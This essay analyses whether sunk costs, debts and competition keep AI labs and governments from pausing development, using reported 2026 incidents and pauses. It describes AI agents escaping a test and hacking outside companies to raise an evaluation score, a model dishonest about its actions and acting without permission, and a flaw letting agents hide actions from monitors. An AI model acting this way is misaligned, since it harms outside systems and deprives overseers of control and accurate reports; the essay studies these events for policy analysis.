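The calculation so far assumes the lab can pay its bills. Suppose the lab with the $10bn cluster has $1.3bn in cash and must repay its lenders $690m every 90 days. Training the new model takes 90 days and costs $40m in electricity, and the model will then bring in $800m every 90 days.

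| Cash left | Train now | Pause with the cluster idle | Pause and rent it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 90 days | $570m | $610m | $1,310m |
| After 180 days | $680m | −$120m | $580m |

At the end of the pause the lab has more cash than if it had trained, even with the cluster idle, because training brings in no money until it is finished. But over the next 90 days, the lab has to pay for training before the new model earns anything. If the cluster sat idle during the pause, the lab runs out of money and needs to find $120m. A sensible lender would provide that if the lab's business is worth $5bn. If lenders refuse, perhaps because the warning has frightened them, the lab could lose the whole $5bn because it can't raise $120m. Renting the cluster out during the pause avoids the problem, so a lab's cash position depends heavily on whether it can find another use for its chips.

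Anthropic could easily survive 90 days. On 30 September it had $131.9bn in cash and short-term investments and $14.8bn of undrawn credit. It raised another $81.3bn in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total, about $228bn, is more than three times what it owes for the following year.

A long stop, however, could use up the $228bn. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, about $68bn a year, and its costs other than computing stayed at about $31bn a year. It would have $37bn a year left for computing, but would owe $70.7bn in the first year and an average of $117bn a year from then until the end of 2030. The $228bn would run out in early 2030, or in early 2029 if rivals took half its customers' spending. The company could last longer than these estimates if it left contracts, rented out capacity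 or cut staff, and some of the $31bn is probably pay in shares, which doesn't use up cash. The estimates also leave out computing bills beyond the $900.9bn, which would make the money run out sooner.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. That should protect it from an ordinary disappointment, but a long halt could stop its revenue from growing for three years, which would be much worse.

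A lab that is close to running out of cash has another reason to continue that is not a bias. Suppose a lab owes $50bn. If it halts, its products and equipment are worth $40bn, all of which goes to the lenders. If it continues, there is a 30% chance that it will be worth $100bn and a 70% chance that it will be worth nothing. Continuing is worth $30bn on average, so halting is better overall, even before counting the harm a dangerous model might do to other people. But the shareholders get nothing if the lab halts, and have a 30% chance of $50bn if it continues. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Shareholders who had bought their shares that morning would have the same incentive.

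## What have AI labs done when warnings came?

Labs have strong financial reasons to keep training after a warning. Even so, OpenAI paused training of its latest models twice between July and October 2026 and cancelled another model shortly before its release. Neither pause lasted more than about two weeks.

### OpenAI's first pause

In July, OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. They also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

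OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company responded to the break-in. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed this work case by case and let it resume under stricter rules. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones.

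Meanwhile, OpenAI had received a second warning. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy dating from 2023. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, as its framework required.

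Most of the public heard about OpenAI's two-week training pause only after it was over. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI "would pause" some training, but the company's own text describes the pause in the past tense. Much of the work on Astra was still on hold then.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. It was the company's first model at the Critical level (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the slowdown delayed it, because the release date had been unclear from the start. The delay was probably short, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the next model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

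### A second pause and a cancelled model

On 20 September an OpenAI research agent gained limited access to the internet during a test. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluating its latest models and using them internally with tools. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to developers kept running.

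Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

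Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement and 11 days after the incident, though OpenAI did not say so publicly until 23 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had used the pause to strengthen its defences and had teams of AI agents test them. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws that the agents found, and barred internet access during frontier training. It planned a new run, with more training meant to keep the model within its task, rather than restarting the one in which the incident happened.

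Three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at completing long tasks without help, but it was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor both at being honest and at asking permission.

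| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research use of frontier models with code or internet tools | July, right after the break-in | Case by case, under stricter rules |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models due for release | After the break-in | Two weeks later, before 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | By 18 August | Unclear |
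| Work on Astra without the stricter controls | 7 August | In stages; Astra released on 3 September |
| Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its latest models | 25 September | 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Never |

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*), so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than OpenAI had planned for an improved Astra, depending on when in October the cancelled model would have come out. In the meantime, OpenAI sold two cheaper models from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

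### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI says the new security rules brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but it gives a figure only for monitoring. Automated systems now check what the models do when they use tools in training and evaluation. OpenAI estimates this uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

This permanent cost may be larger than that of the pauses. If a lab spends $10bn a year on the computing it has to monitor, monitoring would cost $2bn a year, whereas leaving the same computing idle for two weeks would waste about $380m. OpenAI probably used its chips to serve customers in the meantime, so the pauses mainly delayed new models.

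That delay came at a bad time for OpenAI. Its revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7bn, but its operating loss widened from $9.3bn to $12.3bn. Some investors were disappointed that it was growing much more slowly than Anthropic, according to 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. These pressures gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, so it deserves credit for stopping at all.

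But OpenAI did not obviously lose ground to competitors by pausing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because Astra was impressive. OpenAI paused twice that quarter. It may have paused when it had little to lose, with Astra nearly ready and plenty of older products to sell. A lab would lose more by stopping an early training run that it needed to catch up.

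### Anthropic gives up its promise

Anthropic used to promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It removed the promise when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. Its stated reason in the new policy, quoted by Axios, was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

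This is a forward-looking argument, and it could be right. Suppose the leading lab has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if it is careful and a 5% chance if it is careless. If a careful leader pauses, a careless rival overtakes it and the risk rises from 2% to 5%. But if the careful lab learns that it can't control its newest model, and its risk is now 8%, pausing lowers the risk to 5%.

Anthropic's old promise applied only in the second situation, where the argument for carrying on is weakest. The argument still works if a rival would soon build an equally powerful model and control it even less well, for example with a 12% chance of disaster. A lab would have to judge this about its rivals each time, and any lab can convince itself that it is the careful one. The argument is also stronger for long pauses than short ones, since a rival is unlikely to overtake a leading lab in two weeks.

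The timing gives some reason to suspect that the change was an example of escalation. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. If the company expected this when it loosened its standard in February, it did so just as the standard was about to matter. But its argument for the change would be equally strong for a lab that had spent nothing. Anthropic's future computing bills, which run to hundreds of billions of dollars, could also have motivated the change without any bias.

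On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The company had already withdrawn its promise to stop alone, so its call for a coordinated pause was consistent with its new policy.

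Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus the same way, to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will do the rest of what the "Pacing the Frontier" petition asks only if the whole industry does. The petition, signed by more than 1,200 AI company employees, asks the US government to support an international system for slowing development. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Executives who believe that will see a long pause as very damaging, whatever they have already spent.

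OpenAI took a different position in public. In August, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

The two companies' actions differed less than their statements. Over the summer, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had reached real outside systems. According to 北京商报, two of the affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some reinforcement-learning environments and paused "non-essential" training. The word "non-essential" suggests that it kept its most valuable runs going, but this pause is hard to compare with OpenAI's without dates or amounts of computing. Before these incidents came to light, Anthropic had also released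 a safer version of Mythos rather than the full model.

### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Meta disclosed an autonomous hack by one of its models that summer, according to ABC News. Some Meta and Google employees signed the petition, but their signatures do not commit the companies to anything. It is unclear whether Meta, Google DeepMind or xAI slowed any training in response to warnings.

Their silence would not be good evidence that they carried on regardless. OpenAI published the details of its two-week pause only after the pause ended, and it waited three weeks to announce that it had resumed training in October. A lab that paused for two weeks and told nobody would look the same to outsiders as one that ignored the warning. Labs with the most public incidents are also more likely to announce their response, since Hugging Face and its users would have noticed if OpenAI had kept quiet.

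### Who decided that it was safe to resume?

OpenAI's second pause could end once the company itself judged that it was confident enough to resume. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. No outside body has to agree before training resumes.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a trial review of some of OpenAI's safeguards earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

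OpenAI reported in its safety overview that Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised task. But when the UK's AI Security Institute simulated the summer's incidents, Astra also took harmful actions outside its task, according to the AI newsletter Transformer, though it had not been involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to almost none, but Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the break-in, thought OpenAI might have patched those problems one by one and left the underlying cause in place.

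Bad news that arrives after a fix should count for more than the first warning did. Suppose that in August OpenAI was 80% confident that its new controls worked, and that another escape within two months had a 20% chance if they did and a 70% chance if they didn't. After the September incident, its confidence should have fallen to 53%, by the same rule as for the failed plant trials. The alarm did work quickly, which was good news about the monitoring. The second pause was less than half as long as the first, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was learning faster or had become used to such incidents.

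### A safety pause or a bad training run?

刘 reports that some online commenters doubted OpenAI's reason for stopping. They wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and pointed out that outsiders could not see what "finished hardening our systems" meant in practice.

Suppose 10 of 100 large training runs produce a real safety warning and another 20 go badly for ordinary reasons. If labs announce a safety pause after every real warning and after a quarter of the 20 bad runs, the public sees 15 safety pauses, 10 of them genuine. If labs announce one after every bad run as well, the public sees 30, and still only 10 are genuine. So an announcement is weak evidence of a real warning unless people know how often labs mislead them.

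In July, though, there was other evidence. Hugging Face's chief executive commented publicly on the break-in, so OpenAI had not invented it. A few weeks later OpenAI released a model that impressed reviewers, which would be surprising if the paused training had been going badly. The September pause followed an incident that made OpenAI look bad, and the company could have explained a delay in a less embarrassing way.

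The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret because safety and quality overlap. A model that hides what it has done or acts without permission is both dangerous and a poor product for a business that wants to leave it working unsupervised. OpenAI might have cancelled the model for either reason, and outsiders can't test it because they have never been able to use it. GPT-6.2 Astra was open to criticism as soon as it came out. Early testers complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks, though OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

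### Did the labs escalate?

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before its planned release, when it had already paid for nearly all the work. So people don't always put more money into a troubled course of action, and OpenAI did not behave as *Too Close to Quit* would suggest.

But OpenAI may have given up little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It already sold an earlier Astra and was working on a better one. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned an extra $600m before its successor arrived, but carried a 10% chance of another public incident that would cost OpenAI $10bn in lost customers and legal trouble. The expected cost would be $1bn, so executives who cared only about the company's profits would have cancelled it too. The decision therefore does not show what OpenAI would do if most of the harm fell on other people.

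OpenAI had also set a standard before the bad news arrived, and doing so made people in Bowen's study less likely to escalate. Its framework already defined the Critical level, and the company acted the day after it concluded that Astra might have reached it. The framework is much less precise about how to judge whether safeguards are sufficient for work to resume.

The new monitoring rules go further by setting a deadline. When the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. Bowen and Radzicki observed that a project usually continues when its managers can't decide. This rule reverses that default, but only for a single task. OpenAI has no similar deadline for deciding whether to train the next model.

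Some of the record does resemble escalation. After each incident, OpenAI spent more on security and then returned to building more capable models, and it announced in advance that it expected more pauses. When pauses are routine, the company reviews whether the latest fault has a fix, which it usually does, and may never ask whether repeated faults are a reason to stop altogether. This resembles approving a struggling project one quarter at a time. But it may also be the right way to develop a technology with large benefits, if the fixes work.

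OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions years of research and large investments to describe how the company made the model, not why it released it. According to a headline on Fadilpašić's article, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026), however, OpenAI released the model "because" it took years of research and big bets, which would be a textbook sunk-cost argument. The launch text is only mild evidence against sunk-cost bias, since a company with that bias would hardly mention it while releasing its most dangerous model.

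People who made the original commitments still run both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the takeovers Guenzel studied, past costs had the most influence under executives like these. At Anthropic, a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, according to Mowshowitz. Altman has stayed in charge of OpenAI through every pause.

The warnings of 2026 were a mild test of these executives because they concerned agents getting out of tests and a model that misled its users, problems that engineers could hope to fix in days or weeks while customers kept paying. Guenzel found a median delay of 38 days in selling a bad acquisition, and a bias of that size could have made these pauses too short without preventing them. A warning that called for withdrawing a product or stopping indefinitely would put far more of the money at risk.

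## Would governments find it hard to stop?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 delayed one company's models by a few weeks. A government that ordered every lab to stop training, or stopped companies from building data centres, would put much more at risk, including economic growth, household savings and perhaps the country's lead over its rivals. These losses would come after the decision to stop, so they are not sunk costs, and a government can reasonably weigh them if it estimates them well.

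### Growth from data centres

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that AI was behind about a third of US economic growth. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) attributes the figure to the consultancy Oxford Economics. The newspaper attributed this growth to tech companies' spending, data-centre construction and extra consumption by people whose shares had risen.

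Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, got much the same share for early 2026 from a narrower count. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, added up how much software, data centres, power facilities and computers contributed to growth. They then subtracted the effect of net imports, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Axios (2026) gives their results, in percentage points of annualised growth:

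| | Before imports | Effect of net imports | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

AI accounted for about a third of growth in the first quarter, when the economy grew at a rate of 2.1%, but it had added very little three months earlier. Soto and colleagues warn that the result depends on which categories they include and how they treat imports. In the third quarter, growth reached 3.4% and investment in computers rose at a rate of 37.4%, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI-related investment added.

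A government deciding whether to stop needs to know how much smaller the economy would be without data-centre investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated this with the Federal Reserve's economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, so it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. If both the extra spending and the rise in share prices ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, which is far from a recession.

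Furman stresses that this is only one model. MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, expects a contraction in data centres to do substantial damage across the economy, as the collapse of earlier booms in railways and internet cables did. Furman's model is based on several decades of mostly ordinary years, so it might well underestimate the damage from a crash that bankrupted lenders. But a halt would also free builders and capital for other uses. Private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and in Furman's model the boom raises interest rates, which discourages house-building.

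The cost of a sudden stop rises with annual spending. Suppose companies spend $800bn on data centres one year and $1tn the next, and a quarter of it goes to domestic producers. The increase adds $50bn to GDP. If spending stays at $1tn in the third year, it adds nothing to growth, and if it falls to zero, GDP falls by $250bn, or 0.8% of a $30tn economy. So a government that wants AI spending to keep adding to growth needs companies to spend more every year, and each increase makes stopping more expensive. This problem can arise without any bias, and a government that foresaw it would have a reason to slow construction early.

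Halting only training would cost less than also halting construction, because companies could still build data centres to run existing models if customers wanted them. If construction stopped, much of the loss would fall on the countries that export the equipment. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. South Korea may therefore have a stronger economic reason than the United States to oppose a halt, though it has no power over American labs.

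### Household wealth and public money

Share prices matter to a government partly because people spend more when they feel richer. JPMorgan's analysts estimated in 2025 that US households had gained more than $5tn in a year from 30 AI-linked shares, as Fortune (2025) reported. They thought this had raised consumer spending by about $180bn, according to Axios' *JPMorgan* (2025). That is 3.6 cents for every dollar gained. Both Furman and Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, think the rise in share prices has supported the economy more than the building has.

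Past gains are not a reason to continue, but households still hold the shares, so a halt could cost them money. A share price is mostly an estimate of future profits, so adding the fall in share prices to companies' lost profits counts the same loss twice. Wealthy people also own most of the shares. A government could protect poorer households from the effects of a halt for much less than it would cost to keep share prices up.

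Some governments have put their own money into the industry. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants it had already awarded. The money it gave for the shares is sunk, but their value still depends on demand for chips. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200bn for AI, most of it private, but money that is only planned is not sunk.

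### "We can't pause"

On 8 September 2026, weeks after OpenAI's first pause, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a national pause. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes him saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. In June, he had called China getting ahead the biggest risk from AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

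Bessent's argument is not a sunk-cost argument. He did not mention the money companies had spent, and the argument would be just as strong if they had spent nothing. Whether rivalry justifies continuing is a separate question, but the argument depends on a prediction about China that could be wrong.

China's public position is more cooperative. On 19 May a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two countries should work together on developing and governing AI. 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports this statement and Bessent's June reply to such offers. Bessent said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, so the United States had to stay ahead. By this reasoning, a Chinese offer to cooperate and a Chinese refusal are both reasons to keep going. It is hard to see what China could say that would count in favour of a pause,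 though it could still act, for example by letting inspectors check that it had stopped.

American policy was less rigid than this suggests. By November, Bessent was preparing for a dialogue with China on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. President Trump had agreed to the alert system in September but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

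Officials' public reasons may not be their real ones, as with the senators who defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway. An official worried about growth, or about donors in the industry, might talk about China instead. Companies also lobby in private. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits. Money already spent could therefore affect a government indirectly, by creating companies with a great deal to protect and the means to lobby for it.

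### The fall in AI shares

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Two days later US shares lost about $3tn in value, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5%. It regained about 1% the next day.

Trump blamed the Democrats' victory. Investors did have reason to expect more limits on data centres. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, the day after the vote, shares in the power company Vistra fell 14% and those in Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, fell 13%. But the Dow Jones rose 3% that day, when investors already knew the result. Asian markets then fell overnight, and the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm dropped after weak technology earnings.

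MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, blame over-investment instead. In mid-October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7tn on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6tn in related revenue. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 17% the following week. On the eve of the vote, *The AI Selloff Meets Election Day* (Remsburg, 2026) was already describing a brutal week for AI shares. Both explanations are probably partly right. The falls in Vistra and Vertiv are hard to explain without the election, but fear of new rules can't account for the October losses and is an odd explanation for a crash that came a day late.

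The cause of a fall in AI share prices affects what a halt would cost. Suppose AI shares were worth $20tn before the fall and $17tn after it, and would have been worth $14tn under a halt. Before the fall, a halt would have cost shareholders $6tn. If the shares fell because investors expected something like a halt, ordering one now would cost $3tn. If they fell because companies had built too much, a halt would probably leave them worth less than $14tn, perhaps $11.9tn, and would cost $5.1tn. In both cases, a government that looked only at the future would be more willing to halt than before.

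A government that still measures from the old peak would instead see a $3tn loss, and might be tempted to wait for a recovery to erase it. Households might also cut their spending. At JPMorgan's estimate of 3.6 cents of spending per dollar of wealth, a lasting $3tn loss would reduce spending by about $108bn, or 0.36% of the economy, if American households owned all the shares. That is roughly as much as Furman thinks the building had added to GDP. Officials worried about a slowdown would be reluctant to cause another fall.

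Trump became no more willing to restrict AI after the crash. Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*, reports that he wrote the next day that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that it would make states rich. But he already held that view, so his reaction is little guide to how a market shock would affect an undecided government. The crash may still have made restrictions harder to propose. Berkowitz (2026), in *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout*, reports that he also blamed voters, and a politician who wants limits must now expect to be blamed for the next crash.

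### Local votes and new officials

On the day of the congressional elections, voters in 10 states supported some form of restriction or ban in all but one of 41 local measures on data centres. Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to immediately stop approving new data centres until the state had protections for its electricity and water. About 27% of the data-centre capacity that companies plan to build in the United States is in Texas, according to a Wells Fargo estimate that Mollman cites. Members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them.

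States spent years attracting data centres with tax breaks, so limiting them reverses the states' own policy. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026) reports that state legislators were introducing restrictions at a record pace by September. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro ordered developers to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment, and to get local approval before the state would review their permits. Governments can evidently stop encouraging an industry, at least when voters are paying higher electricity bills.

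Opposition also began while most of the spending could still be avoided. MacCarthy reports that companies cancelled $260bn of data-centre projects between January and late October 2026. Opponents can take encouragement from the comparison with Shoreham, where Suffolk County began obstructing the plant when LILCO had almost finished it.

These votes, however, are a weak way to stop dangerous AI. People objected mostly to electricity prices, water use and noise. A town that refuses a data centre can't affect what a lab trains in existing ones, and the developer may build in another state. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis still expected capacity to double in 2027. MacCarthy and Klaus think that scarcer computing would push labs from training new models towards serving customers, but a lab that believes the next model will decide the race might instead cut the computing it uses to serve customers.

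New officials ought to be less attached to what their predecessors began, as new chief executives were in the takeovers Guenzel studied. The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 did not choose the administration's AI policy, and some have backed bills that would let the government block dangerous models. But Trump, who made AI infrastructure a priority, remains president until January 2029. New officials may also decide that leaving would cost too much, as Labour ministers did with Concorde.

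### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, imagines a government making this choice. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI system called Agent-4 that does most of its research. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company's wishes, and a whistleblower leaks their findings to the press. The government responds by putting officials on a committee with the company's leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or go back to a weaker system that people can understand.

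The scenario has two endings, one in which the committee continues and one in which it slows down. The main argument for continuing is that a Chinese rival is only about two months behind and would overtake OpenBrain if it slowed down. Those who want to continue are also helped by the evidence, which is worrying but does not prove that Agent-4 is dangerous. In the first ending, the company makes quick changes to the model and the warning signs mostly go away, which reassures people without showing that the underlying problem is fixed.

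In the AI 2027 scenario, nobody on the committee needs to argue that stopping would waste the money OpenBrain has spent. Its leaders would lose a lot by giving up their progress, but they would be losing future advantage. The scenario is fiction by people who were already worried about AI, so it is not evidence of how a real committee would vote, though it does contain the argument Bessent made 17 months later. A two-month lead is also a poor reason to refuse a short pause, since both of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 would have fitted inside it with weeks to spare.

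## How can bias be told apart from good reasons to continue AI development?

The claim that heavy investment will keep AI labs from halting rests on four premises:

1. Much of the money is sunk.
2. Sunk costs sway decisions of this kind.
3. The people who approved the spending will judge the warnings.
4. The warnings will be ambiguous.

If all four are true, a lab's leaders will tend to interpret unclear evidence as justifying their own spending, and will continue when they should stop. But labs also have unbiased reasons to continue, and the two can look the same to outsiders.

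### How well do the premises hold up?

Much of the money is sunk, although labs such as Anthropic have yet to pay most of it. The executives in Guenzel's study, by contrast, had already handed over the shares whose value affected them. None of the experiments tested whether a bill due in 2033 influences people as strongly as a payment they have already made.

Evidence suggests that sunk costs have a modest effect on such decisions. Guenzel found that they reduced divestitures by 8%. If a lab had a 30% chance of halting development within a year, the same proportional reduction would lower that chance to about 28%. The effect could be larger for labs, which have committed far more relative to their size than the buyers Guenzel studied.

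Labs have stopped work voluntarily. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic later put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.) Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Dario Amodei, who said no incident had prompted the delay, disclosed it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when new shareholders had just paid a high price for growth. The delay would be surprising if sunk-cost bias were overwhelming, but a weaker bias could have shortened it without outsiders being able to tell.

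The people who judge the warnings are mostly the same people who approved the spending. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that AI agents had taken over much of its research work, but that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Those people work for OpenAI. Anthropic is a partial exception, because trustees with no financial stake in the company have chosen a majority of its board since April 2026. The trustees can also demand outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. But *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's share sale, points out that these powers cover models the company has already built, not whether it should train the next one.

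It may not matter very much that the people who started a project also decide whether to continue it. In the 2025 replication of Staw's experiment, responsibility for the earlier choice had only a modest effect, which was no stronger after bad news. Many of the researchers who test models also had no part in signing the computing contracts. They often own shares, but a financial interest in continuing is different from a wish to justify an old decision.

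The best-supported premise is that the warnings will be ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological weapons risk when it dropped its promise to pause. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that results become harder to interpret as models become more capable, and that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing.

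Ambiguity favours continuing only if somebody has to prove danger before work stops. Under OpenAI's rule for Astra, by contrast, an unclear result was enough to restrict work on the model. Anthropic has also applied extra safeguards in unclear cases, but it found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Given these premises, past investment probably biases labs towards continuing when the evidence is unclear. But the bias may be too small to determine their decisions, especially when they have other strong reasons to continue.

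### If others will carry on anyway

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because it thought that stopping alone could make things worse. In a policy passage quoted by PC Gamer, it argued that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Employees of several labs make a similar point in the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure".

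Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if both cooperated. Imagine two labs that can each race or pause. If they make the same choice, each earns $100bn. If only one races, it earns $150bn and the other $50bn. The chance of a disaster is 10% if both race, 6% if one does and 2% if neither does, and a disaster would cost each lab $500bn. These are the average results for the lab making the choice:

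| | The other lab races | The other lab pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Race | $50bn | $120bn |
| Pause | $20bn | $90bn |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with $50bn instead of the $90bn they would have had if neither raced. Past spending plays no part in their decision.

Whatever its rival does, racing earns a lab an extra $50bn and adds four percentage points to the risk of disaster. Racing therefore pays only if the lab expects to lose less than $1.25tn in a disaster. If a disaster would do $10tn of damage and the lab counted all of it, the added risk would have an expected cost of $400bn, and the lab should pause even if its rival raced. In this example, competition explains why a selfish lab continues but does not justify continuing.

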